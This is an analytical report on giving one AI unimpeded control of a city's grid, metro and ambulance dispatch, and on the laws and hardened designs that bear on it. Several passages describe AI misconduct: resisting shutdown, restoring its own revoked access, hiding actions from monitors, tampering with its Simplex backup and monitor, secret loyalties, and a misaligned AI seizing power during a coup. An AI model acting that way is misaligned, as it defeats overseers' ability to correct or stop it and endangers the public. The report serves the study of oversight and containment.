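CISA lists dependency among the risks of AI in operational technology, warning that operators may lose the skills to run equipment manually. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's Public Service Commission also warned of a "growing dependency" when it ordered its audit of utilities' AI. A state official told WXXI News that possible failure or misconfiguration of these systems was a "new risk category".

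Utilities must disclose their AI policies along with the inventory of uses, and the commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted AI governance standards, according to Utility Dive. In Connecticut, the attorney general also asks in his petition how much human oversight each system has, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

The New York order opened an inquiry, so it is evidence of official concern but not of any loss of skill. It mentions uses such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of trees near power lines, which a utility could lose for a week without a blackout. An inventory also can't establish whether staff could manage without the AI. A utility would have to switch the AI off for a shift to find out.

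### Withdrawing the AI from the invented city

Suppose the invented city gave its AI unimpeded access ten years ago, and officials now suspect a serious fault and want to revoke that access. Suppose also that the AI does not resist, although it could use its access to restore its own account.

The officials first need the credentials. The AI has changed the passwords regularly, as good security practice requires, and nobody else has the current ones. If the city kept sealed recovery accounts, engineers can get in within minutes. Otherwise they must visit each site and reset the equipment by hand. With 400 sites, and 20 teams that can each reset four sites a day, this takes five days.

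In the meantime, relays still protect the power lines, and local controllers hold their last set points. But those set points suited demand at the moment of the shutdown, and they fit less well as the evening peak approaches. Metro trains stop once nobody is setting routes for them. Emergency calls still reach the dispatch centre, where staff have to rank them without the AI and find free ambulances by radio.

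The city would also be short of operators. Before the AI took over, 60 operators staffed 12 control desks around the clock, five to a desk. If 10% of them left each year and the city did not replace them, about 21 would remain after ten years (60 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 21), enough for four desks, and none of them would have run a service in that time.

Hiring and training replacements takes time, and more of the old staff leave in the meantime. Gan and Gan describe a case in which an organisation loses 10% of its ability each period and new training takes effect only in the fourth. To last through three periods of loss, the organisation has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the ability it needs. On those assumptions, a city that needs 60 operators throughout would have to start with about 82. This city has 21, so the metro might run a reduced service for years. The remaining operators would at least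 regain some skill by working without the AI every day.

These costs affect whether officials would use the off switch. Suppose a shutdown would cost this city $500 million, and the suspected fault could cause a $3 billion disaster. Switching the AI off saves money on average only if the chance of disaster is above 500 ÷ 3,000, or about 17%. In a city that had kept its staff in practice, a shutdown might cost $50 million, and the threshold would be under 2%. Officials in the dependent city could rationally keep running an AI they thought had a one-in-ten chance of causing the disaster.

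People could reduce the disruption by taking back control of one service at a time, starting with the metro at night. This would suit a fault that develops slowly or a planned replacement, but it would take too long if an attacker already controlled the AI.

### Ukraine, 2015

The best-known case of staff restoring a grid by hand followed a cyberattack on Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Attackers reached the control systems of three regional electricity companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE (2025), an American programme that studies attacks on OT. About 225,000 customers lost power. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that 30 substations at one company, in the Kyiv region, were disconnected for three hours.

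The companies could not use their SCADA software because it was still infected. Field staff went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers themselves. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, an American cybersecurity training organisation.

This is strong evidence that a manual fallback can work, even against a skilled attacker. It also supports the view that the fallback must not depend on the software it replaces. But more than two months later, the affected sites were still running under "constrained operations", according to a US government report covered by NDTV.

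The Ukrainian companies had enough field staff who knew the substations, and equipment that people could operate by hand. The invented city would lack both. SANS warned at the time that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. A city that wanted the same protection would have to keep paying for both the crews and the manual switches, even in years when nobody used them.

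### When a human veto does harm

Supporters of full access point out that a human veto can also cause a disaster if the person holding it hesitates. Whether this risk outweighs the veto's benefits depends on the decision being made.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and a human reviewer catches half of its mistakes. Suppose also that during a severe power shortage, each minute of delay adds one percentage point to the chance of a collapse that would cost $1 billion, so the expected cost of waiting is $10 million a minute. Raising a relay's limit is less urgent. A delay leaves some customers without power, at a cost of $200,000 an hour, but a mistake could destroy equipment and cause $50 million of damage.

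| | Cut off a district to prevent a collapse | Raise a relay's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a human check | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cost of waiting | $50 million | $100,000 |
| Damage from a mistake | $20 million | $50 million |
| Average damage the check prevents | 1% × 50% × $20 million = $100,000 | 1% × 50% × $50 million = $250,000 |

In the first case the check does 500 times as much harm as it prevents, and in the second it is worth having. The supporters are right about urgent protective actions that are planned and reversible, such as cutting demand, isolating a computer or stopping a train before a flooded section of track. People can approve these in advance and review them afterwards. The supporters' objection to the check is much weaker for changing safety limits, installing software or deciding which districts go without power for a week, because a mistake can do far more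 damage than a short delay.

Supervision is harder in an emergency that nobody planned for. Sharma and Pursiainen note that AI can fail when events fall outside its assumptions, while stress and too much information impair human judgement. They propose leaving the goals and limits to people, which requires someone with the authority and knowledge to answer within minutes.

The city also has to decide what happens if that person doesn't answer. A request to cut power to a district to save the grid should go ahead after a few seconds, but a request to raise a relay's limit should expire.

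## Who would command the system, and what does the law require?

Whoever could give orders to a perfectly obedient AI would control every service it ran. That could be a government, the company that supplies the AI, or one official with the right password. Several of the main rules in Europe, North America and China conflict with giving the AI unimpeded access, though none bans such a system outright.

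### The people a ruler needs

A ruler who wants to misuse infrastructure today needs many people to cooperate. To cut power to a rebellious district, the ruler has to persuade or frighten the grid's managers, its control-room engineers and perhaps a crew at the substation. Any of them might refuse, stall or call a journalist.

Suppose such an order in the invented city passes through ten people, each of whom could stop it and has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). With an AI that obeys every order, the chance of compliance is 100%. Real staff influence one another, so fear might make all ten comply, or one refusal might encourage the rest to refuse.

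Refusals like these have stopped a coup. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and soldiers who backed him seized Berlin and declared a new German government. Senior civil servants refused to work for it, and a general strike stopped the city's trains, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days. If one obedient AI had run those services, he would have needed only the right to instruct it to keep them running.

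Workers can use the same power against an elected government. In May 1974, power-station workers in Northern Ireland cut the electricity supply during a strike against a power-sharing administration of unionists and nationalists. The administration collapsed within two weeks. Supporters of central control can fairly say that an AI would protect elected governments from this kind of pressure, but it would also protect someone who had seized power illegally.

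### The analysis of AI-enabled coups

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The interviewer in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) describes the danger they study as people using AI to stage a coup, rather than an AI seizing power for itself.

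They describe three ways in which AI would make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers could build in a secret loyalty that passes security tests and shows itself only after the AI is in use.
- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at hacking, planning and persuasion to gain power.

The proposal would make all three more likely. An AI would replace the roughly 300 people who have sensitive access to the invented city's services. A secret loyalty would work like the backdoors described earlier, except that the AI's maker would have planted it. Whoever commanded the AI would also know more than anyone else about where people travel, when they are at home and which sites are essential to the city. Davidson and his co-authors advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several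 independent suppliers, which is nearly the opposite of the proposal.

There are good objections to applying the analysis here. It deals mainly with armed forces and governments, and controlling a power grid does not amount to controlling a country. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect. The small number of providers made this easy, but the protests against President Hosni Mubarak continued and he fell from power two weeks later. The argument is also a forecast about AI more capable than people. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning and on older cases like Kapp's.

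Another objection is that an AI could refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened staff do. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build in rules against such misuse. This could be an improvement, but the AI would no longer obey perfectly, and somebody would have to decide which orders it should refuse. The rules offer little protection if the ruler can rewrite them, but if nobody can, then nobody can overrule the AI when it refuses an order by mistake.

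A coup could also make misalignment more dangerous. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* says a successful coup would suggest the AI was aligned, since it handed power to the person who gave the order. But the commenter thinks an attempt would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power itself, because the plotters would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it. A ruler who dismissed the engineers for possible disloyalty would also lose the people most likely to notice the AI misbehaving.

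### The supplier's power

A city that buys its AI shares command with the supplier, which can change the AI's behaviour through an update. A supplier may already have used similar control over Polish trains. In 2023, three security researchers reported that software in trains made by the company Newag stopped the trains from running after they had been in rival firms' workshops. Newag denied writing such code. The train operators could not settle the matter themselves because they did not control the software.

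Dependence also lets the supplier charge more. In the earlier example, switching off the AI would cost the dependent city $500 million. Spread over a ten-year contract, that is $50 million a year, so the supplier could raise its annual fee by almost that much before it became cheaper for the city to leave. In a city that had kept its staff in practice, a shutdown would cost $50 million, so the supplier could add only about $5 million a year.

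The supplier could also withdraw the service because of a dispute, a bankruptcy or an order from its own government. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) warns of this risk to businesses that build important work around hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers. If the supplier is abroad, a foreign government with no legal authority over the city could stop the city's metro by ordering the supplier to withdraw the service.

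A city could avoid some of this by running a copy of the model on its own computers. The supplier could then no longer switch it off or change it without the city's permission. But the city would have to find and fix the model's faults itself, and the copy might still contain a secret loyalty from its training.

### Whose electricity goes first

Some of the AI's decisions would be political, no matter how well it understood the grid. Suppose the invented city is 20 megawatts short for three hours on each of ten evenings, so customers must go without a total of 600 megawatt-hours. Residents of a rich district would pay $8,000 to avoid losing a megawatt-hour, while those in a poor district would pay $4,000.

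| Plan | Calculation | Loss by this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the poor district every evening | 600 × $4,000 | $2.4 million |
| Alternate between the two | 300 × $8,000 + 300 × $4,000 | $3.6 million |

An AI told to minimise the loss, measured in money, would cut off the poor district all ten times. Residents there would pay less to avoid a cut, partly because they have less money, so their cold evenings are given a lower dollar value. Sharing the cuts would raise the measured loss by $1.2 million, and the city has to decide whether fairness is worth that.

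Some governments decide in advance the order in which customers lose power. Britain's emergency code sorts ordinary customers into 18 groups that would lose power in turn for three hours at a time, and protects certain essential sites. China's grid dispatch regulations require local governments to approve the list that sets the order of cuts, and dispatchers then carry out the cuts. Both arrangements separate choosing the priorities from operating the switches.

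A ruler could also disguise punishment as a technical decision. If an opposition district lost power every week, officials could blame an overloaded line. Today, an engineer with the meter readings might be able to prove them wrong. But if the AI administered the only logs of those readings, whoever commanded the AI could have it change them.

### Could the public govern a central system?

Supporters reply that democracies already govern powerful central bodies. Norway's state owns the company that runs the country's main grid, and few people see this as a step towards dictatorship. A city could likewise own its AI, put it under an elected council and publish the priorities it has to follow. This could make decisions about power cuts more democratic than leaving them to separate private companies.

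The reply is persuasive about central coordination. To make it work for an AI, the council would have to control more than the legal ownership:

| What the council would have to control | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The AI's goals and the weight given to each service | The AI follows priorities that differ from the published ones |
| Updates to the model | The supplier changes the AI after the council has approved it |
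| Administrator accounts and recovery passwords | The council votes to stop the AI, but nobody can carry out the vote |
| A separate copy of the logs | Officials disguise a political power cut as a fault |
| Staff and money to run the services without the AI | The council cannot afford to dismiss the AI or its supplier |

These controls are incompatible with unimpeded access. The council would have to approve any change of priorities, and it could use the recovery password in its safe to revoke the AI's rights. Public ownership could make a powerful central AI acceptable to many people, but only if the city kept the outside limits that the proposal would remove.

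Elections alone would not be enough of a safeguard. Voters who elect a council every four years cannot stop an abuse that takes an evening, and a majority may approve of mistreating a minority. Courts and independent regulators would also need their own access to the system's logs and the power to order changes.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and imposes duties on them. These uses include AI that serves as a *safety component* in electricity, gas, water, heating or road traffic, and AI that ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. High-risk status does not prohibit a system, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) points out, but it does require human oversight.

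The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, build in automatic logs and show that it is accurate and secure. The design must let people understand the system's limits, override its decisions and stop it safely, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it in these ways. An AI whose access nobody could readily revoke would be very hard to reconcile with these duties.

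The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for infrastructure and emergency dispatch from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties therefore do not apply yet.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a private company puts an AI into service before December 2027, the duties apply only once the AI's design changes significantly, and the company can install more copies of the same model on the same terms. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private grid operator that deployed its AI before December 2027 could in theory avoid the duties for years, though it would have to forgo major upgrades.

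#### What counts as a safety component

The amended Act defines a safety component as a part that prevents or reduces risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore couldn't avoid these duties by calling a grid controller an efficiency tool.

According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the duties in the Commission's draft guidelines apply only if the AI directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and the state has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity.

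In the draft's examples, an AI that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic is high-risk, but one that only gives traffic managers information is not. An AI that monitors a grid for signs of instability is also high-risk, while one that forecasts demand is not, if other systems handle safety. AI used only for cybersecurity is also outside the infrastructure category, so these duties might not apply to the defending AI discussed earlier, despite its deep access. The draft predates the July amendment, so the final version may differ.

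A company could not avoid the rules by dividing its controller into several agents, because the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. Adding a person to approve decisions would not change the high-risk classification either.

The Act requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them, but it exempts critical infrastructure. This leaves a gap in how the Act covers rationing, because a city would have to assess an AI that ranks ambulance calls but not one that decides which district loses power.

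#### Rail

Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to AI in products covered by EU rail law, and the Act leaves the detailed duties to the rail rules. The European Union says those rules will adopt matching requirements "in due course". The AI Act's classification of such products as high-risk takes effect on 2 August 2028. Until then, the existing approval process for trains and signalling continues.

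The main EU directive on rail systems does not cover metros, so national safety law would provide most of the rules for the invented city's metro. One AI running the city's grid, dispatch centre and metro would be subject to at least three sets of rules, and no single approval would cover how it linked the three systems.

### North America

NERC's reliability standards are binding on the companies that run the high-voltage grid in the United States, and most Canadian provinces enforce them too. One standard requires these companies to staff the control-room positions that affect reliability with NERC-certified people. A company can let software send commands, as it does with automatic generation control, but it must still keep certified people in those positions.

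Another group of standards protects the grid's control systems. Companies must place important systems behind an electronic perimeter and allow only necessary connections. They must check the backgrounds of people with access and, within 24 hours of dismissing anyone, remove that person's remote access. They must also authorise and document changes to the software on their more important systems.

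An AI that changed this software without approval would appear to break the last rule. A company might try to approve all the AI's future changes at once, but NERC wrote the standards for human staff and outside suppliers, and regulators would probably doubt that this counts as approval. In the United States, a violation can cost more than $1 million a day.

These standards cover little beyond the high-voltage grid. Most local power lines, the metro and the ambulance service come under other rules, so a city could not rely on NERC to limit an AI's access rights everywhere. Security guidance for AI applies more widely, but it is voluntary.

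### China

China regulates the grid's control systems tightly while promoting AI in the energy industry. Rules in force since January 2025 require power companies to separate their control networks from their management networks with one-way gateways, so an AI on the management side could not directly control the grid's equipment. The dispatch regulations also require control-room staff to pass an examination and hold a certificate.

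Separate regulations from 2021 cover computer systems that are critical to power, water, transport and other services. Operators must check the backgrounds of people in key security posts. If they buy a product that might affect national security, the purchase must go through a government review, which lets the state block a foreign supplier.

None of these rules sets a general limit on how much authority an AI may hold. They deal with networks, staff and purchases, and they protect the state's control over infrastructure more than they limit it. If a central government wanted one AI under its own command, few independent bodies could refuse.

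### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require large AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It is not law, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the AI from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely. A government that built an AI only for its own use would fall outside these definitions.

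The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after finding that a serious incident had occurred, such as an AI resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, so there would be no switch in a government building. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

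The bill also counts an AI that pursues an unintended goal, for instance by changing "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorisation. This wording would be hard to apply to the proposed system, because an AI with unimpeded access has permission to change the rules. If it raised a relay's threshold and a transformer burned out, officials might have to show either that it was pursuing an unintended goal or that the damage had reached $100 million.

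A shutdown order could endanger a city that depended on the AI. When writing the general rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and could require companies to plan how to switch to a backup system or an earlier version. For an emergency order, the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident.

The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the secretary took up to five days to decide. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives no such right to the company's customers, so the city could not challenge an order that stopped its metro. If the supplier were American and the city foreign, the city's own government would have no formal say either.

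Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports two other objections from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. He doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and he fears that companies would do the minimum the rules required instead of competing on safety. The speed objection is serious for infrastructure, though an order could still end a slower failure.

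The article also repeats the complaint that the bill was a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face incident. The sponsor's posted draft, however, is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

### Does any of this forbid the proposal?

No rule described here says that one AI may not run several services. The conflict is with unimpeded access:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main conflict with unimpeded access | What they would still allow |
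|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later | People must be able to oversee and stop the AI | One AI with broad operating rights under oversight |
| NERC standards | Binding on the high-voltage grid | Certified staff; authorised software changes | AI that sends commands within approved limits |
| Chinese grid rules | Binding | Isolated control networks; certified staff | AI inside the control network, under the dispatchers |
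| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill only | The developer must be able to shut the AI down | A government's own AI, with no outside switch |

A country could change its laws to adopt the full proposal, but it would have to repeal or rewrite several protections, and the public would have a chance to object. If an operator instead expanded an AI's access rights a little each year, the public might never get that chance.

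### Who would pay for a failure?

The AI could not be liable, because the law does not treat it as a person who can own or owe money. Victims would have to seek compensation from the city, the company that ran the service, or the AI's supplier, and each could blame the others. For example, the supplier might say the city had removed the safeguards, and the city might say only the supplier could have understood the fault.

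Under the EU's AI Act, a city that turned a general-purpose AI into a grid controller would generally take on the maker's duties. The original supplier would have to hand over documents and explain the system's known weaknesses, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its AI into a high-risk system. A supplier could put that ban in its terms and leave the city responsible for a model it did not build.

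New EU product liability rules help people who suffer physical harm. They cover products sold from 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can ease the burden of proof in very technical cases. The rules do not cover a factory's lost production, which can be a large part of the cost of a blackout.

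American victims may find it harder to recover their losses. A man who fell on dark stairs during New York's 1977 blackout sued the power company, Consolidated Edison. Another court had found the company grossly negligent, but the state's highest court rejected his claim in 1985 because the company's customer for the stair lighting was his landlord. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT had sovereign immunity, which protected it from lawsuits over the 2021 blackouts.

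Contracts can also limit how much a supplier owes when its product fails. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike failure at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed much of Delta's lawsuit to proceed. An AI supplier with a similar contract would have less financial reason to prevent rare disasters, unless the city insisted on a much higher limit.

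Chinese electricity law requires power companies to compensate customers and others for damage from operating accidents, with exceptions such as natural disasters. Where the state owns the company, much of that money ultimately comes from the public. The public would also bear much of the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe almost anywhere else, because few utilities, suppliers or insurers could pay for it.

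## How would a hardened design work, and what would it cost?

A hardened design would let the AI see every service, plan for all of them and operate much of the equipment, but people and independent devices would control its limits. On rough assumptions, it would cost the invented city about $11.5 million a year, mostly in wages. Security agencies currently advise an even more cautious approach.

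### What the agencies advise

The official position comes from two sets of joint guidance, one published by CISA and its partners in December 2025 and the other by ASD's ACSC and its partners in May 2026.

| | AI in operational technology (December 2025) | AI agents (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Nine agencies from seven countries | Six agencies from five countries |
| Scope | Machine learning, language models and agents used with physical equipment | Mainly agents built on language models, in IT networks |
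| Safety decisions | Language models "almost certainly should not" make them | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| Human approval | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop | A person approves high-impact actions beforehand |
| Data and access | Push data out, with no persistent access in | Never grant "broad or unrestricted access" |
| Status | Voluntary | General advice |

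CISA warns about using AI for safety decisions because it may not be reliable enough and because language models can invent plausible but false information. It doesn't forbid AI from controlling equipment, but it advises caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also recommends points where a person can intervene when an AI is updating control logic.

ASD's ACSC says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. It recommends putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

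Switching a city's power lines is not a low-risk task, so the design below gives an agent more authority than the May guidance recommends. A city that followed that guidance strictly would not let an agent operate the grid at all. Neither document is binding, though some of the laws described earlier impose similar duties.

### Data out, commands in

In the redesigned city, one-way gateways copy readings from the control networks to the computers where the AI works, so an attacker who takes over the AI has no standing connection to the equipment.

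The AI sends commands to equipment through a command gateway, a small program that accepts only a fixed list of messages, such as "open breaker 14" or "hold train 6". The list contains no message for changing a relay's threshold or creating a user account, so malicious instructions hidden in a contractor's report cannot make the AI do either through the gateway.

The permissions behind these messages are narrow and temporary, following least privilege. ASD's ACSC recommends credentials that expire when a job ends, and says agents should not be able to change their own privileges. It also suggests giving agents separate roles. In the city, the agent that reads fault reports cannot send commands, and the agent that sends commands receives only a plan in a fixed format. A misled planner could still write a harmful plan in the right format, so the gateway has to check what each plan would do.

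Suppose a power line is carrying 900 amperes, its relay disconnects it at 1,000, and the AI's plan would add 60. The gateway's calculation could be wrong by up to 50 amperes, so the gateway must allow for 900 + 60 + 50 = 1,010 and refuses the plan, even though the real current might have been only 960. Engineers can reduce such false refusals with better measurements, but they cannot eliminate them without letting some overloads through.

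Commands that are harmless individually can also add up to a blackout, so the gateway limits their combined effect. The AI cannot disconnect more than 100 megawatts in any ten-minute period without approval.

The independent safety systems stay in operation behind the gateway. The gateway predicts the current from a map of the grid, while a protective relay measures it. If the map still shows a line that fell an hour ago, the gateway may approve a command that overloads another line, but the relay will disconnect that line. Sharma and Pursiainen note that recent international standards work covers this arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions protect equipment that an AI controls.

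### A simpler controller that can take over

If the AI stops working or keeps sending bad commands that have to be refused, something else has to run the service. The Simplex architecture handles this with a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple controller that has been verified, and a monitor that switches control between them.

The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that may contain errors and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not alter them, and a small third program checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct and usually fast, whatever the fast program contains.

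The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. A sophisticated controller normally flies the aircraft, and a simpler one based on the older 747's control rules serves as a backup. Sha explains that the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

With physical equipment, the monitor has to act while the simple controller can still recover. A metro train travelling at 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre a second every second, needs 20² ÷ (2 × 1) = 200 metres to stop. If the monitor checks once a second and the AI holds the speed steady, the monitor must take control 220 metres before an obstacle, because the train will cover 20 metres before the next check. If the AI asks to accelerate at the same rate, the train will be 20.5 metres closer after a second and will need 220.5 metres to stop, so the monitor must take control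 at 241 metres. The monitor therefore has to test the AI's next command as well as the train's present position.

#### A test on a small power grid

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the same reasoning to a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar panels' voltage, with a conventional controller as backup.

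They first derived a score, h, that is negative in every unsafe state. They proved that from any state with a positive score, the backup could keep the voltage safe. The monitor switches to the backup when

predicted h after the next step − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

It also switches if the microgrid is so close to its operating limits that it could cross them within one step.

In the simplest set-up, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the backup. The monitor preserved most of this advantage. When the researchers substituted a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage, the monitor did not take over until about three steps, or 10 milliseconds, before the voltage would have passed its limit.

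They then searched for inputs that would fool the neural network. From 100,000 starting states in each of three set-ups, they found 19 that made it break the voltage limit. With the Simplex design, the voltage stayed within the limit in all 19 cases, and the neural network got control back within a fraction of a second.

This is good evidence that the design can contain a faulty or deceived AI without slowing it much. But the test covered only one voltage in one small simulated grid, and the proof assumed accurate equations with no random noise. Nobody has equations like these for a whole city or for its ambulance queue.

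#### Where the guarantee ends

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if its backup and monitor both run correctly. An AI with administrative access could change either one, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

Someone also has to define "safe" precisely enough for a monitor to check. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, call this a bottleneck, since "maintain a safe distance", for example, has no exact meaning until someone specifies the conditions. They also warn that a monitor with flawless logic can still fail if its information about the world is wrong, for example because a camera missed a pedestrian. They still recommend Simplex because it separates an AI's capability from its authority to act.

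The backup doesn't always have to be proven safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace that proof, which lets engineers use a more capable backup.

The right backup also depends on the service. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one for a fighter jet about to hit the ground, a fixed manoeuvre in which the jet rolls and pulls up. A metro train can run to the next platform and stop. A power grid cannot stop, so its backup has to hold the voltage steady, leave most switches where they are and cut off customers if the frequency falls. Emergency dispatch can fall back on sending the nearest free ambulance to the most urgent call. These backups would perform worse than the AI, but well enough for a few hours.

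### The people who hold the other rights

In the redesigned city, separate teams administer the grid, the metro and the dispatch centre, and no person or AI has administrator rights over more than one. A fourth team keeps the logs on computers that the AI cannot write to directly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends isolating logs in the same way and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

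Irreversible actions need approval from two people, though neither guidance document requires this. For high-stakes actions, ASD's ACSC asks for agreement among several AI agents plus a human's approval. A second person adds protection if the first is bribed or careless, and agents built on the same model might not provide that protection.

Two reviewers who each miss half of the harmful requests will together miss a quarter of them if they work independently, but still half if the second trusts the first. Automation bias makes such trust likely, so the city gives the reviewers different jobs. One runs the power-flow calculation, and the other telephones the crew at the site.

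The last layer is a manual fallback. Staff rehearse it every three months by running each service for a full shift without the AI. CISA also suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

The city can use its drills to time the whole interval from an AI's first unsafe behaviour to confirmed containment, as Thapa and colleagues argue operators should. Suppose detection takes one minute, checking the alarm four, deciding what to do five, cutting off the AI one and confirming the result four. A detector twice as fast would save only 30 seconds of those 15 minutes, so the city would gain more by deciding in advance who may cut the AI off.

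### One storm in the redesigned city

The city divides the AI's actions like this:

| Service | The AI acts alone | People must approve | The AI cannot do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Reroute power if no line would overload; cut up to 100 megawatts from an agreed list for 30 minutes | Reconnect repaired lines; extend the cuts | Write new relay settings; change the list |
| Metro | Hold trains; bring them to the next platform | Cut power to a line | Change train protection or the interlocking |
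| Emergency dispatch | Assign ambulances while dispatchers watch; move spare ones | Send ambulances to help another city | Rewrite the rules that rank calls; edit records |

One winter afternoon, the forecast shows a severe storm. The AI moves four spare ambulances to districts that fallen trees may cut off, and recommends where repair crews should wait. The grid company's managers agree and call in extra staff.

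At 18:02, a tree brings down a power line. A relay disconnects the line in a fraction of a second, and 12,000 homes lose power. The AI finds another route to 9,000 of them, the gateway's calculation shows no overload, and their power is back within a minute. The other 3,000 homes are on the damaged stretch and have to wait for a repair crew.

Utilities already use software that works this way. Oracle (2021) describes software that switches power automatically if its plan causes no overload, and otherwise waits for an operator to review the plan. According to NEMA's *Integrating a fault location isolation and restoration system*, such software can restore power to the undamaged parts of a line in seconds, whereas locating a fault and restoring power without it can take 20 minutes to several hours.

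**18:25.** A second line fails, and 8,000 more homes lose power. A neighbouring line could supply them all if it carried 1,200 amperes. Engineers have tested two settings for its relay, 1,000 amperes for ordinary weather and 1,150 for freezing weather. A separate thermometer reads below zero, so the AI may select the higher setting, which is enough to reconnect 5,000 homes.

To supply the other 3,000 homes, the AI requests a new setting of 1,200. Two engineers check the line and approve the setting for four hours. The relay accepts new settings only when someone turns a key on its panel, so an engineer has to drive to the substation. The homes go without power for 40 minutes, although the line could have supplied them safely the whole time.

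At 18:50, a power station fails, leaving the city 60 megawatts short. Within seconds, the AI cuts power to 30,000 homes, using a list that excludes hospitals, gas compressors and the pumps in the metro tunnels. Engineers approved this response months earlier, so nobody has to approve it now. After 30 minutes, people must decide whether to continue the cuts, following the city council's published priorities.

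The AI also proposes closing a metro line to save 20 megawatts, which would spare 10,000 homes from the next round of cuts. It brings the trains to platforms on its own. A metro controller then approves the power cut, but the breaker will not open until track sensors show that every tunnel is empty. This takes six minutes.

At 19:40, a communications mast fails, and readings from the northern districts stop arriving. The monitor removes those districts from the AI's control, and simple local controllers take over. The power stays on, but no system searches for better ways to route it there until the link returns.

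**21:00.** Crews have repaired several lines, and the AI sends 40 requests for approval within ten minutes. If each takes three minutes to review and two pairs of reviewers are working, the last request waits an hour.

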